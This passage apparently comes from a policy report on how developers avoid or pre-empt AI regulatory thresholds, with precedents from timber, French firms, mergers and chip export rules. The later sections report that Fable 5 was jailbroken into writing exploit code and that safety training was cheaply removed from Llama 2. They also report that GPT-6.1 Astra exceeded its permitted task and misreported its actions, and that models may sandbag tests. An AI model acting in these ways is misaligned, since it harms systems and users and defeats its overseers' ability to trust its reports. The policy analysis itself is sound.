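| 30 years | 27.8 per cent | 33.8 per cent |
| 50 years | 44.1 per cent | 50.9 per cent |
| 70 years | 61.5 per cent | 67.8 per cent |

At any age, trees were six to seven percentage points more likely to be harvested where woodpeckers were common than where they were scarce, and the average age at harvest was about three years lower. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably cut much earlier, rather than every owner cutting slightly earlier. The average would fall by three years if one owner in ten cut trees at 40 years instead of 70.

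"Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act" estimates that North Carolina landowners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres of forest to avoid the Act's restrictions. Under ideal conditions, that forest could have supported 25 to 76 colonies of red-cockaded woodpeckers. The Sandhills, the region with most of the state's woodpeckers, had 371 colonies in 1990. The Act also stopped owners from cutting forests where woodpeckers already lived. Because the data cannot show how much habitat this saved, the study establishes that some owners evaded the Act but does not establish that the Act harmed the species overall.

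*Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, a separate study by Zhang, found the same behaviour. Owners close to known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their trees, and more likely to clear the whole plot when they did. But when Lueck and Michael (2004) extended their work to the 1990s, they found little evidence of early cutting in that decade. By then the Fish and Wildlife Service had relaxed the rules. A 1992 draft manual halved the land an owner had to protect for each colony, and from 1995 an owner who protected the existing woodpeckers could get a promise of no further restrictions if more arrived. The timing suggests that owners stopped cutting early because a new colony would cost them less, although other changes may have contributed.

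The restriction in this case began with an event, the arrival of a colony, rather than on a set date, and owners could make that event less likely. Capability thresholds for AI also depend on an event, usually a test result. A developer could do the equivalent of cutting the trees by avoiding a test that might reveal a dangerous ability and oblige it to add expensive safeguards. OpenAI did the opposite with Astra by testing the model further after the first warning, but it was following rules that it had written and could change.

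A definite proposal can bring a much faster response. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report that North Carolina landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months of 1999 as they usually did in a year, after state regulators proposed stricter drainage rules.

### French companies that stop at 49 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers, send the government detailed reports on its staff, and follow more expensive procedures for large layoffs. Some companies therefore stay at 49 when they would otherwise have grown slightly larger.

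Economists call this bunching. If a threshold changes behaviour, too many cases lie just below it and too few just above. To measure bunching, they count the cases at each size and fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold. They extend the curve across the threshold to estimate how many cases would be there without the rule. Then

excess cases = cases observed just below the threshold − cases expected there.

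The same subtraction just above the threshold gives the number of missing cases. The method assumes that nothing except the rule would make the numbers jump there.

In France, as in many countries, company sizes follow a regular pattern known as a power law. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records of French companies from 1995 to 2007, including about 200,000 manufacturers. Away from the threshold, the number of manufacturers with n employees was roughly proportional to n^(−1.8). Without the rule, the number with 50 employees should therefore be

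(50/49)^(−1.8) ≈ 96 per cent

of the number with 49, a difference of only 4 per cent. In the data, the number rises just below 50 and then falls sharply. It returns to a regular pattern at about 59 employees, but at a lower level than before.

The rise below the threshold shows that some companies stayed small to avoid the duties. The lower level above it shows that larger companies also employed fewer people than they otherwise would have, because the duties made each worker more expensive. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The estimate ranges from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent under other assumptions about how quickly a company's output grows when it adds workers.

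Crossing the threshold by hiring a fiftieth employee raised a company's regulatory costs modestly, from nothing to about a fifth of an average worker's wage on the main estimate. Even so, 12 per cent of companies with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47 and 2 per cent of those with 52. A small jump in cost can change behaviour if it is easy to avoid and is followed by a continuing expense.

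### Mergers below the notification threshold

In the United States, companies planning a large merger have to notify the antitrust authorities and wait before completing it. The size threshold determines only who must report. A smaller merger that harms competition is just as illegal, but the authorities may never hear of it. In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold to $50 million, from between $10 million and $15 million.

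Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) used this change to measure the effect of notification, comparing newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero, and newly exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply. Mergers between companies in different industries did not rise in the same way, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019). This makes it unlikely that smaller mergers had simply become more popular.

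Wollmann's study shows that companies took advantage when a higher threshold exempted their mergers from notification. It did not measure bunching, in which companies shrink their mergers to fit below a threshold. The study is still relevant to AI laws that mainly require developers to notify or report, because the companies responded to the scrutiny that follows a notification, not to the paperwork. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) reports that in 2020 the authorities investigated about 8.4 per cent of the mergers that were up to $50 million above the threshold. For mergers below it, they had no reports from which to start an investigation.

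Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objects that the additional mergers did not necessarily harm anyone. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* did find harm in one industry, kidney dialysis, where exempt mergers almost completely avoided enforcement, left fewer competing owners and raised patients' hospitalisation and death rates.

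### Chips designed to fit an export limit

The closest precedent to an AI compute threshold is a limit on the chips that developers use for training. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Exporters needed a licence if a chip reached both a performance score of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The performance score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

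Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified its more powerful H100 in a similar way to make the H800.

| Chip | Performance score | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed under 2022 rule | Licence needed under 2023 rule |
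|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded both its limits, one on calculating speed and one on data exchange between chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and left the calculating speed intact. The H800's calculating speed was more than three times the rule's limit, yet Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. Slower data exchange is a disadvantage in training, where thousands of chips work together, but developers can partly make up for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s.

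In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange threshold, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. It also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip. This extended the licence requirement to some smaller chips with a score of at least 1,600, because a buyer could otherwise have combined many of them to get the same computing power. Exporters had to notify the government before selling some weaker chips, including many with scores between 2,400 and 4,800.

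Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just below 2,400. The revised rule left Nvidia's Chinese customers with a much slower chip, since the H20 had less than a sixth of the H800's calculating speed. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too. With each revision, Nvidia lost the design it was using and was left to look for another.

In November 2022, about a month after the Commerce Department published the rule, Nvidia confirmed the existence of the A800, a chip redesigned to fit the rule's numerical limit. This shows how quickly a capable engineering company can redesign a product to fit such a limit. It doesn't show how common this behaviour is, because it involves only one company and a handful of products.

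Like the 2022 chip rule, California's duties for large developers apply only when two thresholds are both exceeded, in this case compute and revenue. A developer with several billion dollars in revenue would not give up most of its sales to avoid writing a safety framework, but it could avoid the requirement by keeping every model below 10^26 operations.

### Why bunching is hard to detect in AI training

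A study like the French one would look for many models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and few just above. There are far too few models for this. Of the models on Epoch AI's list of May 2026, about fifteen were between the two thresholds. If these were spread evenly over the tenfold range on a logarithmic scale, the number expected between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would be

15 × log₁₀(1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.5.

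Three or more would fall in that band by chance about 17 per cent of the time, so finding twice the expected number would be weak evidence that developers were avoiding the threshold.

Inaccurate figures make the problem worse because they put some models on the wrong side of the threshold and fill in the gap above it. Garicano and colleagues had this difficulty even with official tax records, because different French laws count employees in slightly different ways. In their illustration, bunching becomes almost impossible to see once the typical error reaches a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. Outside estimates of training compute could easily be wrong by that much, and McCandlish has said outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's compute.

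Official records are of limited help because developers notify the European Commission only about models above its threshold. The Commission can therefore look for a shortage of models above the threshold, but it can't see whether they might be clustering below it. Merger authorities have the same problem with mergers below their thresholds.

Economists also need a stable pattern to compare the data with. French company sizes followed roughly the same curve for years. But training compute for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, so the expected number of models near a fixed threshold changes within months. Developers that save compute for commercial reasons may also end up well below a threshold rather than just under it. A lack of bunching would then be weak evidence that the threshold still covered the most capable models.

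Looking for bunching around a date has similar problems. The truck study could detect a shift of a few thousand sales because companies bought about 14,400 trucks in an average month. The comparison of AI release dates around two deadlines covered only ten releases. Nvidia's redesign was obvious without statistics because the company published its chips' specifications. Most AI developers do not publish their models' training compute, so evidence of deliberate avoidance would probably have to come from internal plans, court cases or employees.

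### What made the response large or small

Whether people rush to act before a limit applies appears to depend most on how much the limit would cost them. Truck buyers responded strongly to the most expensive standard, and forest owners no longer cut early once hosting a colony cost them less. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend phasing in standards or rewarding early compliance, because buyers have less reason to hurry when costs rise gradually. They also predicted no rush before later greenhouse-gas standards for trucks, since the EPA expected fuel savings to repay the higher purchase price.

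In AI, transparency reports cost little, while the European duties and Illinois's yearly audit cost more. The duties and the audit also expose companies to outside scrutiny, which companies in the merger case seem to have been avoiding. AI companies will therefore probably try harder to avoid the duties and the audit than to avoid transparency reports.

A threshold can also have little effect because the people it covers no longer need to cross it. In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that both countries already had less need for extremely large tests by then, as they turned to missiles that carried several separately targeted warheads. Similarly, a threshold of 10^26 operations can have little effect on AI developers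 that can reach the frontier with fewer.

Longer notice matters only until people have enough time to act. Truck buyers knew about the 2007 standard for about six years, but purchases spiked only in the final months. California's three months gave a developer enough time to release a nearly finished model early, but probably not enough to plan and train a new one. The EU's fourteen months were enough for both. Companies can stay below a threshold without advance notice, as Nvidia did after the 2022 rule.

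Early action is also more attractive if existing assets stay exempt and keep their value. A truck can run for many years under the standard in force when it was built. AI models usually go out of date much faster, which makes an exemption less valuable. But the European extension also covers later improvements to a model, while an exempt truck keeps its old engine design.

AI developers differ most from truck buyers in how easily they can adjust the regulated quantity. A developer can plan a training run of almost any size or stop it early, and a small cut costs little capability. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer that cuts its training compute by 10 per cent can expect better methods to make up the loss in

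log(1 / 0.9) / log 3 ≈ 0.1 years,

or about five weeks. A run planned at slightly more than 10^26 operations could therefore be brought below the Californian threshold at almost no cost.

Larger cuts set a developer back much further. A developer that planned to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut its training compute by four-fifths to stay below the European threshold, and would then need about a year and a half of progress at the same rate to recover. A leading developer could not easily accept that delay. Smaller developers whose models would only just exceed the threshold are therefore more likely to avoid it. If they did, the regulator would lose information about the weaker models that would have exceeded it, not the most capable ones.

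## Are AI models easier to undo than physical changes?

The trucks that companies bought ahead of the 2007 engine standard stayed on the road for years, and regulators could do little about them. An early AI release may be easier to correct, because a developer can take a model running on its own servers offline within hours. If regulators can count on developers to do this, it matters less that a model was released before a threshold applied.

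A developer that switches a model off still has it, other people may have copies, and researchers remember how to build another. Some of this is harder to undo than constructing a building or even felling a forest.

### What a regulator might want to undo

Undoing a model can mean six things. The developer can cut off access to the model or delete its weights, the stored parameters it needs to run. Someone can try to recover copies that have left the developer's control. A government might also want to remove knowledge of the training method, repair the harm the model has done, or end its users' dependence on it.

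The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would be far more expensive to train than to delete or copy. Training it would take about 25 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed, or $50 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. Stored at two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 800 gigabytes and fit on a portable disk. Deleting them takes minutes, but copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes only about eleven minutes.

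| What has to be undone | Cost to make | Cost to undo | Visible to outsiders? | Proof that it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | A training run and a launch | Low for the developer, higher for customers | Yes | Anyone can try to use the model, but not check internal use |
| The developer's weights | Tens of millions of dollars or more | Minutes of work and the lost investment | No | Mostly the developer's word |
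| Copies held by others | Almost nothing | Usually impossible to complete | Rarely | None |
| Knowledge of the method | Often years of research | Impossible | Only if published | None |
| Harm already done | Often little | Anything from a software repair to beyond repair | Often late | Depends on the harm |
| Users' dependence | Months or years of use | Switching costs and public anger | Partly | Falling use of the model |
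| Cleared old forest | Little, since the timber sells | Seventy years or more of regrowth | Yes | Inspection |
| Finished building | Months of work, often millions of dollars | Demolition and the lost investment | Yes | Inspection |
| Nuclear test | A national weapons programme | Impossible | Yes, if large | None, since contamination and test data remain |

A landowner can clear a pine forest in days, and no regulator can speed the regrowth of the old trees that woodpeckers need. A city can demolish a building at a known price. Of the three, a nuclear test is most like a discovery in AI research, because the scientists keep what they learned whatever their governments later agree. Outsiders can usually detect all three kinds of change through aerial photographs, a visit or seismometers, but copying a file leaves no such trace.

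### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government had two leading AI models switched off three days after their release. Anthropic had launched them on 9 June as versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

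According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the Commerce Department required an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use the models. This included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day. The order did not ban the models outright, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

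The government acted on a report that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. In a letter quoted by Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" in addressing the risks. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order.

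The government could also reverse its decision to suspend Fable 5. If a regulator wrongly lets an owner clear a forest or orders a house demolished, the loss is permanent or expensive to repair. Anthropic could bring Fable 5 back exactly as it had been, so a mistaken suspension would have caused disruption only while it lasted. This makes it easier to justify suspending a hosted model on incomplete evidence.

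Suspending one model does not remove an ability from public use if another available model has it, so the suspension may have done little to keep the reported abilities from attackers. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, but others could repeat the test because these models were publicly available.

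The order also left the weights with Anthropic. It restricted foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees could apparently have kept using and improving the models.

Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 users got this protection without doing anything, because all their requests pass through systems that Anthropic can update.

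Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It said no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. But it supported a legal power to block unsafe models. Under a draft bill it circulated later in the year, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

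Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, told business customers to consider whether they needed ways to check the nationality of people using AI. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that businesses should either avoid the newest models or use open ones that they can own. If frequent suspensions led many customers to choose open models, those customers would be using models that no government can suspend.

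A government can avoid some of this disruption by acting before a model launches. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a similar decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it went beyond the task it had permission to do, or did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

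OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 without disrupting customers, because none relied on it yet. The company also lost little of its technical investment, because it reportedly kept the base model, the product of the main training run, for further training. Shelving a release like this is closer to leaving a finished building empty than to demolishing it.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, only 50 days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation. OpenAI had also briefly paused training its most capable models, and resumed only after cutting off their access to the internet. If capability doubles every four months, the frontier advances by about a third in 50 days. But OpenAI had wanted time to establish stronger safeguards, and a short delay may have been enough for that.

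It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 grew out of the shelved model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU, covers the original Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". It came out before either update and does not specify which later versions share Astra's base model. If GPT-6.2 did use the shelved base, most of the work behind the cancelled version remained in use.

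### How much time deletion buys

Deleting a model's weights goes further than shelving its release. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models after accusing them of misusing personal data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the resulting models and algorithms and confirm this in a sworn statement. The FTC gave similar orders to WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops.

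These orders show that a regulator can require deletion, but none of the three concerned a frontier language model. The FTC wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have used, and deletion achieves that even if a competitor has a better model. But a regulator worried about a dangerous ability has to stop the ability from coming back.

Undoing a model becomes harder each year as training methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, retraining a model to the same capability takes a third of the original compute after one year and one twenty-seventh after three. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the cost would fall over those three years from $50 million to less than $2 million, even if chips became no cheaper. The developer would get a new model with similar abilities rather than the original, but the difference hardly matters if the danger comes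 from those abilities.

A competitor may get there first. If the deleted model was the only one with a particular ability, the delay before the ability returns is roughly

delay = the smaller of R and L

where R is the time its developer needs to train a replacement and L is its lead over the next developer. Suppose that retraining takes four months and the closest competitor is seven months behind. Deletion then buys four months. Forbidding the developer to retrain would extend this to seven, and a longer delay would require rules for the competitor as well. If someone already has a stolen copy, deletion buys no time at all.

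A few months can still help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier version of Mythos only to selected organisations, so that they could strengthen their defences before such abilities spread. Deleting a publicly released model could give defenders similar time to prepare, if attackers had no copy. But defenders would also lose access to the model, so a restricted release may help them more.

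### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. OpenAI, which released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, could remove the files from its own pages, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded them. Restricting who may download a model doesn't always help. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a link to the weights on the online forum 4chan. Meta demanded that websites take them down, but copies continued to circulate.

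The developer also can't repair a copy that someone else runs. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 in June because it controlled the servers. A person who downloads an open model can leave out any such classifier and retrain the model to ignore its safety training. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, can preserve the larger model's abilities even if every copy of its weights is gone. Suspending the larger model stops a company from collecting more answers but does not affect the smaller models it has already trained.

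Training methods are even harder to contain, because people remember them and move between companies. Keeping a method secret may only delay others. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to o1 in mathematics and programming, and published both its weights and a description of its method. Other developers had probably learned from o1-preview that reasoning models were worth pursuing.

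Copies become less of a concern in some ways as they age. Ordinary users move to better models, and running the 400-billion-parameter model at full precision takes at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A government could make a particular model harder to run by pressing cloud companies not to host it. But compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would reduce the requirement to three chips, which a small criminal group could afford. And a model that can help someone make a biological weapon today will still be able to do so when better models exist.

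Even a developer that wants to delete a model cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Computer scientists have designed tests that show a particular device has been wiped. The verifier fills the device's entire memory with random data, then asks for a calculation that the device can perform only if it has stored all of that data, which leaves no room for the old contents. Such a test can check one machine or a whole data centre, but it cannot detect a copy on a disk stored elsewhere.

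Nuclear disarmament is easier to check in this respect. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency later compared the country's records of how much enriched uranium it had produced with the amount it still held. They could not be certain that the records were complete, but enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, and each gram can be in only one place. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so a regulator has no total number of copies to compare with those that remain.

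### Harm, investment and attached users

Removing a model does not reverse what it has already done. Rai mentions that one of OpenAI's experimental models accessed a database belonging to an Australian health system. Deleting that model would not restore the privacy of any records it had read. A company that suffers an attack can repair its software and replace stolen passwords, usually at its own expense, but other harms, such as deaths from a biological weapon, cannot be repaired.

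Companies also build and buy things for their models that remain after a model is gone. If OpenAI deleted Astra, it could train a successor with the same chips, buildings and power connections. News Anyway, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. A company with bills that large needs revenue from its models, so it has a strong reason to resist their withdrawal, as do its investors and suppliers.

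Money already spent on a project can help it survive a legal defeat, as happened with the Tellico Dam in Tennessee. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the government could not complete the nearly finished dam, because it would destroy the habitat of the snail darter, a small endangered fish. The government had already spent more than $100 million on the dam, which helped its supporters persuade Congress to exempt it from the Endangered Species Act the following year. The valley was then flooded.

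Users can resist in a similar way. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many people complained that the new model felt colder or disrupted their work, and some said they had lost a companion. About a day later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by the company's count 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

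GPT-4o's safety was in question when OpenAI removed it. That April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update within days because it made the model excessively flattering, and critics worried about users who had become emotionally dependent on the model. This attachment was both a reason to retire the model and an obstacle to doing so. A company under a legal order would not be free to give in to its customers, as OpenAI was, but those customers could still appeal to legislators.

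A model is probably harder to withdraw the longer it has been in use. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days when access stopped, and GPT-4o for 15 months. Businesses need time to build a model into their products, and people to form habits around it. Any older general-purpose models that are still popular when the EU's extension ends in August 2027 will be harder to withdraw than they would have been in 2025.

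### Legal rules against changing the facts first

Lawyers have long dealt with people who act before a rule or judgment can stop them. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The same duty applies to a state that has agreed to be bound by a treaty not yet in force, unless its entry into force is unduly delayed.

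Article 18 bars a state from defeating a treaty before it takes effect, but doesn't require the state to obey it early. Suppose two countries sign an agreement to return each other's stolen paintings. A government may keep the paintings on display until the agreement takes effect, but burning them would defeat the agreement. Similarly, if a treaty banned models with a certain dangerous ability, a state could probably still train such a model before the treaty took effect, because it could delete the model in time. Publishing the model's weights would probably not be permissible, because the state could not take them back.

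The rule has large gaps. A state can release itself by announcing that it will not join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Article 18 also binds only states, and none of the four AI laws is a treaty. EU law has a similar principle for directives, which member states must write into national law by a deadline. In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that before that deadline, governments must not adopt measures that would seriously compromise the result the directive requires. But the AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly, and the principle restrains governments. Neither rule therefore prevents a company from releasing a model the day before its duties begin.

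Courts can restrain companies more directly with an interim order, which keeps things as they are until a trial. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a party seeking such an order must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an order. Harm is irreparable if neither money nor a later judgment can put it right.

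Judge Richard Posner put the underlying reasoning into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant the order if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂.

Here P is the chance that the party asking for the order will win at trial, H₁ is the irreparable harm it will suffer if the court refuses, and H₂ is the irreparable harm to the other side if the court grants the order.

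Whether a release can be reversed can change whether a court should delay it, even when the model and the legal case are the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator asks a court to delay a model for two months. The regulator has a 20 per cent chance of winning at trial, and the delay would cost the developer $100 million that it could not recover. If the developer plans to publish the weights, and this could cause $1 billion of lasting damage, the two sides of the formula are $200 million (20 per cent of $1 billion) and $80 million (80 per cent of $100 million), so the court should grant the delay. If the developer will instead keep the model on its own servers, the regulator can have it switched off after the trial, and lasting damage before then might be only $50 million. The first figure falls to $10 million, which is less than $80 million, so the court should refuse.

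Judges rarely have such numbers, and they can disagree about the same dispute. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. According to News Anyway, an appeals court refused to suspend the label, but another federal judge paused it.

*Wrotham Park Estate v. Parkside Homes*, an English case from 1974, shows what can happen without an interim order. A developer built houses in breach of a legal restriction on the land. The neighbouring estate sued but did not ask the court to halt construction, and families were living in the houses by the time of the trial. The judge agreed that the developer had broken the restriction but refused to order demolition, which he considered a waste of much-needed homes. He instead awarded the estate 5 per cent of the developer's expected profit, so finishing the houses had in effect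 let the developer ignore the restriction by paying a modest fee.

### The fait accompli and its limits as a comparison

Political scientists call this kind of move a fait accompli. One side takes a limited gain without permission and relies on the other to accept it rather than escalate. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), Dan Altman counted 112 cases since 1918 in which a state seized territory from another, and only 13 in which a public threat persuaded a state to hand it over. A threatened government can refuse and wait, but one that has already lost the land has to risk a war to get it back.

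A model's release shifts the burden in a similar way. Before release, a developer may have to persuade a regulator that the model is safe, but afterwards the regulator has to justify taking it away from its users. Anthropic's objection in June was based partly on the number of users.

The comparison is weak where a government regulates a company within its own borders. A state that loses territory has no higher authority to restore it, whereas the Commerce Department needed only a letter to stop Fable 5, and Anthropic complied the same evening. Land also keeps its value for generations, while a model that is not covered by a rule because it was released early can be out of date in a year or two. The states in Altman's study meant to take something from an opponent, but most developers release models to compete with one another, and any advantage they gain over a regulator may be accidental.

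In other respects, the comparison makes AI models seem easier to undo than they are. A developer can't take back model weights once they are published, whereas an army can withdraw and leave the land intact for its former owner, and both sides can see that it has gone.

Altman's findings apply best to relations between countries. If the United States or China trained a model that the other considered intolerable, no court could force that country to delete it. The other government would have to threaten or bargain, and it could not confirm that a promised deletion was complete.

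## Does early progress defeat the purpose of a threshold?

Early progress can defeat one purpose of a threshold and serve another. A threshold of 10^26 operations spares small companies, as intended, when a start-up builds a useful model with less compute than that. But if a leading laboratory can build a model that breaks into computer systems with the same amount, the threshold fails to bring that model under scrutiny. Legislators and researchers have given thresholds five main purposes, and early progress harms some more than others.

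| Purpose | Most harmful kind of early progress | How bad the damage is | Can anyone repair it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing models for closer scrutiny | Below the line in size | Severe at 10^26, smaller at 10^25 | Mostly, by lowering the line and testing the missed models |
| Informing the government | Inside the company, or below the line in size | Serious | Records can arrive late, but lost warning time is gone |
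| Requiring safeguards before release | Release before the duties begin, or internal use | Limited for hosted models, severe for open weights | Yes for hosted models, no for open weights or stolen copies |
| Sparing small developers | None | None, though some large developers escape too | Yes, by changing who counts as small |
| Capping capability | All three | Severe | Rarely |

### Choosing which models to examine

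Like Heim and Koessler, Pistillo and colleagues treat compute thresholds as a first filter that triggers further scrutiny, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (2025). *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 article in Transformer, adds that testing every new model instead would be expensive for start-ups and would mostly find nothing.

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, ten of them above the threshold, and five of the 200 are dangerous. If all five are above the threshold, testing those ten models finds them and clears the other five. If three are below it, even perfect tests find only two. Closer testing can clear harmless models above the threshold, but it can't find dangerous ones below it because those aren't tested.

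A compute threshold works as a filter only if dangerous abilities appear first in models above it. In 2024 its defenders had three reasons to expect this. The most capable language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. Heim and Koessler also expected improvements made after the main training run to remain incremental, so a model could not skip several generations of pretraining. And they thought the link between compute and capability would change gradually, giving regulators time to adjust the threshold.

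Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has weakened all three. McCandlish's disclosure shows that models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP have advanced the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, yet o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o. Compute for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training keeps adding this much capability for so little compute, a future model could greatly exceed the abilities legislators had in mind while using a fraction of the threshold compute.

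Gradual change gave legislators time to adjust their thresholds, but they did not use it. Illinois adopted a threshold of 10^26 in July 2026, the same figure as the October 2023 executive order. If efficiency triples each year, Illinois would have needed a threshold of about 5 × 10^24 to cover the same capability. Heim and Koessler had recommended checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needed changing. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, had described 10^26 only as a starting point for regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

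The case against the alternatives has held up better. Heim and Koessler rejected capability tests as a first filter partly because the tests come late and a company or a model could deliberately score low. OpenAI recognised Astra's dangerous abilities only after it had begun to use the model, and models have become better at telling tests from real use. The evidence against setting the threshold at 10^26 is therefore much stronger than the evidence against using compute as a first filter.

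### Hooker's objections

The computer scientist Sara Hooker rejected compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calling existing ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her central premise is that small models are catching up with large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

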